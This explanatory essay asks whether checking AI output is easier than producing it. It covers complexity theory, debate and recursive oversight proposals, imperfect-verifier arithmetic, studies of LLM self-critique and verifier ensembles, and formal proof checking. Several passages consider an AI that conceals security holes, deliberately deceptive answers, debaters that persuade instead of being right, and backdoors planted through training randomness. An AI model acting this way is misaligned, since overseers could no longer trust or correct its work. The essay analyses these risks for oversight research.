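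Another reply compares the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily make a twelve-inch pile, so a customer who is brought one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile and doesn't need better instruments. Similarly, a checker can refuse any program that does not obviously halt, because it needs to reject every bad answer but can also reject some good ones. Many websites already work like this when they let users write in a restricted format instead of full HTML, since harmless HTML is possible but hard to recognise. The drawback is that the checker rejects every good answer it can't recognise.

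Rejecting doubtful answers doesn't protect a checker from wrong answers that look clearly right. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns colouring maps, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A maker trying to deceive the checker could search for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Participants in that discussion disagreed about how common such cases are. One had looked at entries in a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and found the tricks easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out. A sceptic replied that nobody would notice the really difficult examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. But difficulty comes in degrees, so if undetectable flaws were common, we should also find many that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone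 has pointed them out, and researchers can look for those.

### Security holes and silent critics

The claim that a program has no security holes is harder to check than a report of one hole. If the program runs in polynomial time on inputs of limited length, the claim has the same form as "no assignment exists", because a successful attack is a short certificate that the program is insecure. For programs in general, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide any property of what programs compute, unless every program has it or none does. A programmer can avoid risky features and keep the program simple, but a reviewer has to examine every place where someone might have hidden a flaw.

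An AI system could help by searching a program for security holes, since a person can confirm each report by running the attack. We could fix the hole, ask again and continue until the system reports nothing, but then we have to trust that it hasn't missed any. If a program has 20 holes and the system finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Repeated searches help if the misses are random, but not if the system can't detect a certain kind of hole or conceals it.

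A formal proof can be checked rather than taken on trust. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that informal expert review will not scale as models produce arguments beyond what experts can follow, so formal proofs in languages such as Lean will matter more. Such a proof establishes that a program meets its specification. Someone must still judge whether the specification describes what people want, and writing it can take as much work as writing the program. The essay suggests that a machine might never be able to do that part, since knowing what a person wants may require being a person.

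### Refrigerators and unlisted requirements

In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, Wentworth applies this to ordinary goods. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. He has often had a sore neck, for example, and only later worked out that the position of his chair, desk and screen caused it. Buyers don't check for such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

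Wentworth could not write down a test that the best refrigerator for his own long-term values would pass, and he concludes that choosing one is outside NP. A reader of his post replied, more accurately, that this is not a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is hard, but anyone can describe a slow method that works. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best refrigerator, because the buyer first has to discover what to look for. Neither P ≠ NP nor a faster computer therefore has any bearing on the choice.

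Wentworth wrote the essay to explain a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. According to Wentworth, Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it safe to delegate alignment research to AI systems. Several readers objected to this account. One pointed out that "checking is easier than producing" and "checking is easy" are different claims, and that Wentworth's examples count only against the second. A buyer who can't find every fault in a refrigerator can still tell that it keeps food cold, and would find it much harder to build a better one.

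A reader accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to check" to "most important ones are". Wentworth answered that he needs only one. If our survival depends on a property of an AI system that we can't check, then we can't safely delegate the work of ensuring it. Both sides can be right about their own cases. Someone who buys a mediocre refrigerator is still better off than someone who has to build one, so for shopping it is enough that checking is easier than making. But when a single hidden fault would be disastrous, the checker must be able to find it, whether or not checking is easier than making.

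### Wei's verifier's law

Wei proposes a link between checking and training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means that a task meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
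3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check corresponds closely to the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked from worse to better.

The reason is that training consists of many small adjustments, and each needs a clear signal.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He acknowledges that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so benchmarks contain few examples of what happens when those conditions fail. Factoring a product of two 1,000-digit primes meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because a number that shares most of its digits with a factor is no better than any other wrong answer. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples to get a graded score, but if the model fails on every example, the average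 is zero and doesn't indicate how to improve. The law is consistent with this example only because it is limited to tasks that are "possible to solve", and the five conditions don't determine which tasks those are.

The idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one is more useful as practical advice. People can often make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. Suppose good tests for a programming task take 40 hours to write, each check then takes a minute, and a solution takes two hours to write. If there is only one solution to check, writing the tests and running them takes about 20 times as long as writing the solution. After about 20 solutions, the total time spent on checking is about equal to the time spent on writing solutions, and beyond that it is less.

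Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's examples are fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet, which would take years even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

### Leike's principle

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which discusses OpenAI's plans, Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research. If so, people could leave most of the research to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating it. His examples include sports, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build. He says the principle fails for nutritional supplements, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to judge them, and low-quality products are common.

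His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet in an experiment two separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time, because both would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same flaw.

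Leike accepts that cryptography provides exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a scribble is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that some data is an encrypted dog. A member of the audience at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Cryptographers can make either task the harder one, so their examples don't show which is usually harder elsewhere.

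He also accepts that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer unaware of this would miss it in the training code. If reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they can't test it by running it, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a concealed flaw.

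Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else. But readers of human research usually assume that the author is trying to get it right, and they can't assume this about an AI system whose motives are the subject of the research.

His proposed remedy is to let AI assistants help with evaluation, in stages. At the first level are tasks that people can judge unaided. At the second are those they can judge with an assistant trained on first-level tasks, and so on. For research, the second level contains work without any flaw that a person could confirm if someone pointed it out. In symbols, work $x$ qualifies if

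$$\text{for every } y,\; y \text{ is not a confirmable flaw in } x,$$

which has the form of a coNP claim. The third level contains work that has no sound refutation, so that for every objection $y$ there is a confirmable flaw $z$ in the objection. Each level adds another "for every" or "there is", as in the polynomial hierarchy above NP. Leike regards it as an open problem how to know which level a task is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

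### Questioning a stronger prover

A weak checker can verify much more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier with random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. An honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and any prover has only a low probability of convincing it of a false one. IP is the class of problems with such proofs. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

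We can see how this works on the three-variable formula used earlier. Suppose the prover claims that it has exactly five satisfying assignments. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1-(1-x_1)(1-x_3)-x_1x_3(1-x_2)$$

equals 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for the others, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 5. The verifier could add up eight values, but with $n$ variables there would be $2^n$. It therefore asks the prover to leave $x_1$ as an unknown $X$ and add up the values over the other variables. The honest reply is $X+2$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, then picks a random number, say 7, and asks the prover to justify the value there, which is 9. They repeat this for each variable.

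| Round | Prover's reply | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Verifier's random number | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X+2$ | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | $7X+1$ | 9 | 4 | 29 |
| 3 | $15X+7$ | 29 | 2 | 37 |

Finally, the verifier computes $g(7,4,2)$ itself, gets 37 and accepts.

A prover who claims six assignments must send a different first reply, such as $2X+2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks one of 1,000 numbers at random, the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value there. At 7 it gives 16 instead of 9, and the prover must then defend another false claim. Over all three rounds, the verifier accepts the false count with probability at most 3 in 1,000. For longer formulas the replies are polynomials of higher degree, and both sides calculate modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short.

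By the same method, a prover can show that a formula has no satisfying assignments, even if no short certificate exists. The verifier doesn't need to assume any limit on a dishonest prover's computing power, as long as that prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers. But to convince the verifier of a true claim, an honest prover must be able to add up exponentially many values.

### Debate

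A judge can rely on a second expert instead of mathematical questions. A member of Leike's audience described talking to physicists about theories too difficult to follow, and learning more by getting two of them to argue. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information.

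If the judge can do polynomial-time computations and both sides play optimally, debates of polynomial length can decide every problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who hears only a single, unanswered statement can decide only problems in NP. Suppose a computation takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and its memory fits on one page. One debater claims that the result is "yes" and writes down the contents of memory at the halfway point. The other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after 40 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

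The method works only if the honest debater plays well. If the opponent misstates the halfway point and the honest debater picks the wrong half, the judge accepts the false claim. Debate adds this risk to the one in interactive proofs, where an honest but weak prover fails to establish a true claim.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image. When two competing programs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested how well competition selects evidence, not how well it exposes false statements.

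In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sorted several proposals by the complexity class each could reach under optimal play, treating the human judge as a polynomial-time computer.

| Proposal | What the systems do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Assistants help a person evaluate the next system, as in Leike's levels | PSPACE |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a judge | PSPACE |
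| Market making | One system predicts what the judge will finally believe, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXPTIME |
| Debate with cross-examination | A debater can also question earlier copies of its opponent | NEXP |

NEXP is like NP but allows certificates of exponential length and exponential time to check them. Hubinger also showed that some versions of market making, and of a scheme in which a person consults copies of an AI system trained to imitate that person, can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all. These versions let participants refer to texts too long to read in full.

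These results describe what a weak judge could safely accept from optimal debaters. They do not increase what real systems can solve, because a polynomial-length debate between two models with polynomial budgets has the same limit as any other search procedure. They also assume that training produces optimal debaters, when it might instead produce debaters that are better at persuading than at being right.

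Even a truthful debater may be unable to do the computation that its part requires. In the example above, the honest side must know what the memory contains after half a trillion steps, which is feasible for a computation of $2^{40}$ steps but not for one of $2^{300}$. Beth Barnes and Christiano described a related difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either side knowing where. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument is right only 37 per cent of the time. But an honest opponent who has to name the faulty step can only guess, and will appear wrong to the judge nearly every time.

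Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with forms of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that can take exponentially many. These debates cover fewer problems than PSPACE, because the honest side must be able to establish the answer with a polynomial amount of work. In 2025 they proposed a version for arguments with many parts. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the faulty one. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument fails this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 per cent.

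## How well language models check answers

A program that samples answers until a verifier accepts one may run out of budget before it finds a right answer, or it may return a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. A larger budget helps only with the first problem.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A sample is both right and accepted with probability $pa$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

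$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because rejecting one sample does nothing to improve the next.

If 1 per cent of samples are right ($p=0.01$) and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers ($a=0.95$) and 5 per cent of wrong ones ($f=0.05$), then out of 10,000 samples it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 16 per cent of accepted answers are therefore right. If $f=0$, every accepted answer is right, but the program needs about 105 samples on average to find one it accepts, instead of 17. When the budget is large, false acceptances reduce accuracy, while false rejections only make the search take longer.

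The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by $a/f$, which is 19 in this example. If we keep $a$ at 0.95, we can work out how strict the verifier must be for 90 per cent of accepted answers to be right.

| Chance that a sample is right | Required $a/f$ | Wrong answers it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9 | 1 in 9.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 81 | 1 in 85 |
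| 1 in 100 | 891 | 1 in 938 |
| 1 in a million | 9 million | 1 in 9.5 million |

Harder problems need a stricter verifier because the search produces more wrong answers for each right one. Best-of-$N$ could work despite tiny success rates in the SAT examples because a clause checker never accepts a wrong assignment. If the checker accepted any fixed fraction of wrong assignments, however small, nearly every answer best-of-$N$ returned would be wrong once the formulas were large enough.

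Checking each answer several times helps if the verifier's mistakes are independent. In the example, requiring two acceptances raises the figure from 16 per cent to 78 per cent, and requiring three raises it to 99 per cent. But a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again for the same reason.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared self-critique with checking by an ordinary program. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds to revise a rejected answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, joined points must have different colours. The other two kinds were Blocksworld and a disguised version of it with the objects and actions renamed. These are the percentages solved.

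| | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Program checks 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse at every task except ordinary Blocksworld. In a separate test of its checking, it accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Because $a$ is smaller than $f$, the formula gives a lower accuracy for accepted colourings, 11 per cent instead of 16. The actual score was lower still because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including its correct answers, and its later attempts were worse. In Blocksworld it accepted 85 per cent of correct plans and 19 per cent of wrong ones, which is accurate enough to be useful.

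Graph colouring is NP-complete, but checking a colouring takes only one pass over the list of connections. People who expect self-critique to work cite this asymmetry between solving and checking, but GPT-4 could not exploit it. Its critiques often mentioned connections that didn't exist. When Stechly and colleagues showed it correct expressions in the Game of 24, it calculated the value as 24 in 82 per cent of cases but approved only 79 per cent, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

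Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the checker is reliable. Their results on three of the four tasks support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 per cent, well above what 25 fresh samples achieved.

### Weak tests and the value of stopping early

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the outputs with expected results. A wrong program will still pass if no test exposes its fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, kept those that passed its original tests, and ran them on a much larger set of tests. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers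 in a list but also rounded decimals to integers, and it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of sampling could make those models match GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. A simpler explanation may be enough. According to the formula, a lower $p$ makes accepted answers less reliable even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often.

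They also penalised mistakes. If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-c$, returning a program raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 80 per cent for $c=4$. With that penalty, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even ignoring the computation used.

This is compatible with the formula, in which the number of samples makes no difference, because the formula applies to one question at a time and a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. The program usually finds an accepted answer to an easy question within a few attempts. The questions still open after that mostly have a low $p$, so an answer accepted late is more likely to be wrong. Stopping early therefore leaves mainly hard questions unanswered.

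### Two meanings of the generation–verification gap

Researchers use the phrase "generation–verification gap" for two different quantities. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it as the accuracy of the answer that a verifier picks from several samples, minus the accuracy of a single sample. A large gap is good in this sense, because it shows that choosing among answers works better than giving one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues' *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share for which the verifier picks a right one, so a large gap is bad and means that the verifier misses right answers.

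Even a positive gap in the favourable sense doesn't prove that a model can check answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* finds such a gap on three datasets when the verifier is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without examining any of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models check facts better than they recall them. An earlier study found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models on invented facts to control how much they saw of each one, and found that checking beat recall only within a certain range of exposure. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect a gap here, since a model that can't look up a date must remember it either to state it or to confirm it.

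### Combining verifiers that are often wrong

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 open models as verifiers. Some are reward models, which are trained to score answers, and the rest are ordinary language models prompted to judge answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method then chose one. The percentages are averages over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

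| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4 |
| Self-verification | 66.9 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9 |

Weaver does much better than the plain average because it gives reliable verifiers more weight. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by that verifier's $a/f$, and each rejection multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-f)$. Suppose a good verifier has $a=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, and a poor one has $a=0.6$ and $f=0.4$. If the good one accepts an answer and the poor one rejects it, the odds rise sixfold. In a plain average, the two votes would cancel out.

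To set these weights, Weaver has to estimate each verifier's reliability without knowing the right answers, which it can do from how often the verifiers agree. If $S_i$ is 1 when verifier $i$ accepts and 0 when it rejects, then for two verifiers with independent mistakes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_i,S_j) = p(1-p)(a_i-f_i)(a_j-f_j).$$

We can compute the left side, a measure of agreement, from the votes alone. Three verifiers give three such equations, which are enough to find each $a_i-f_i$ if we know $p$ and assume that the verifiers are better than chance. We can then use each verifier's acceptance rate to find $a_i$ and $f_i$ separately. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all its verifiers at once. It uses correct labels for only 1 per cent of the questions, mainly to estimate $p$.

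The assumption of independence is doubtful, since models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. If several verifiers share a mistake, the method counts one error as several pieces of evidence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a set of olympiad problems for which very few of the sampled answers were right, as the formula predicts.

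Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, so some of the correct answers among the 100 samples are probably lucky guesses with bad reasoning. The 91.9 per cent for a perfect verifier may therefore overstate how often the model really solved the problem. The models are also old, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

### Trained verifiers for proofs

Written mathematical proofs are harder to score than short answers because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and described the verifier used to train it. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained the verifier to match scores from human experts.

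A verifier trained only on scores can give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and rewarded the verifier for reports that passed this check. This resembles Leike's proposal to rely on flaws that a person can confirm, except that a model does the confirming. As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so DeepSeek also kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. Using a large amount of computation to write and check proofs, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. This result doesn't show how well the verifier would do on research mathematics, where a proof may be far longer and few experts can supply the scores.

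### Finding bugs with and without the rule

A software reviewer may not know what the program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment that separates this difficulty from that of checking the code. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have obeyed. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

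| Method | Rule not given | Rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct informally | 8 | 21 |

Once the model knew the rule, it found almost every bug. Part of the improvement must come from the hint, because the researchers gave the model the exact rule that the code broke. A real reviewer would have a long list of rules, most of which the code obeys. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms, so it measures how often the model catches bad code but not how often it would reject good code.

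Newer models did better without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by 2024 even without seeing the code, so they had probably read about them. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The models therefore probably did get better at checking, but by less than the full results suggest.

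### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker brings $f$ close to zero. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step of a proof against basic rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is best-of-$N$ with an almost perfect verifier, and it works even for proofs that nobody could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 has about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and had full confidence in it a day after the announcement.

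The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, one bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

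The larger weakness is outside the kernel, because someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If one formal statement in 50 is mistranslated, about one accepted proof in 50 proves the wrong thing, however good the kernel is. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long, but the translation was easy to check because the theorem takes one line to state. A program also confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's shared mathematical library. Translations are harder to check for most programs, because their purpose can't be stated in one line.

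### What the software proofs cover

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a verification company. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs, which total 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

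The project avoided much of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into precise statements and then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could not establish this. Claude also found bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

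But "doesn't crash" is a modest requirement, which an image decoder could meet by returning a blank picture for every file. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program running on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and they don't apply where that model differs from the real machine.

A stronger specification can still leave a lot out. The main theorem about a file-compression program verified in Lean, quoted on the blog kirancodes.me, states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged files or files made by other programs. The blog's author had a Claude agent run the program on more than 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere, one in the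 software that runs Lean programs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the finding that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

Models can also write specifications, but someone then has to judge whether they are right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude on a benchmark that requires a formal specification of each programming task. They considered 98.8 per cent of its specifications arguably valid, while the benchmark's own check, which compares them with a reference version, accepted 81.3 per cent. The two assessments differed on about one task in six, even though these were small exercises with written descriptions.

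AI agents may leave people much less to read. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that Google DeepMind used agents to verify the messaging app's encryption code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for human review. If that means 1 per cent of the Lean code, people still have about 65,000 lines to review. They also depend on the agents to flag the right parts.

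### Judging research proposals

No program can check whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model being tested has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

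The researchers themselves agreed on only an estimated 53 per cent of preferences before the discussions. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77 per cent, and these pairs became the test. TASTE therefore leaves out close decisions, which are presumably harder.

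Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so its score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agent work.

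Fable 5 may be worse at comparing proposals that answer the same research question. It scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If these are part of the 92, as the design implies, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same question give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Better instructions might correct that.

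The labels are also experts' opinions about which proposal in each pair is better, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes be right. Nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see which leads to better research.

If we nevertheless treat the labels as correct and use a judge to pick the best of 16 proposals in a knockout tournament, the best proposal has to win four comparisons. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time picks it about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random draw and 35 per cent for a judge that is right 77 per cent of the time. With 1,024 proposals, the best one must win ten comparisons, and the 60 per cent judge picks it only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a model gains little from writing a thousand proposals if its judge is this weak.
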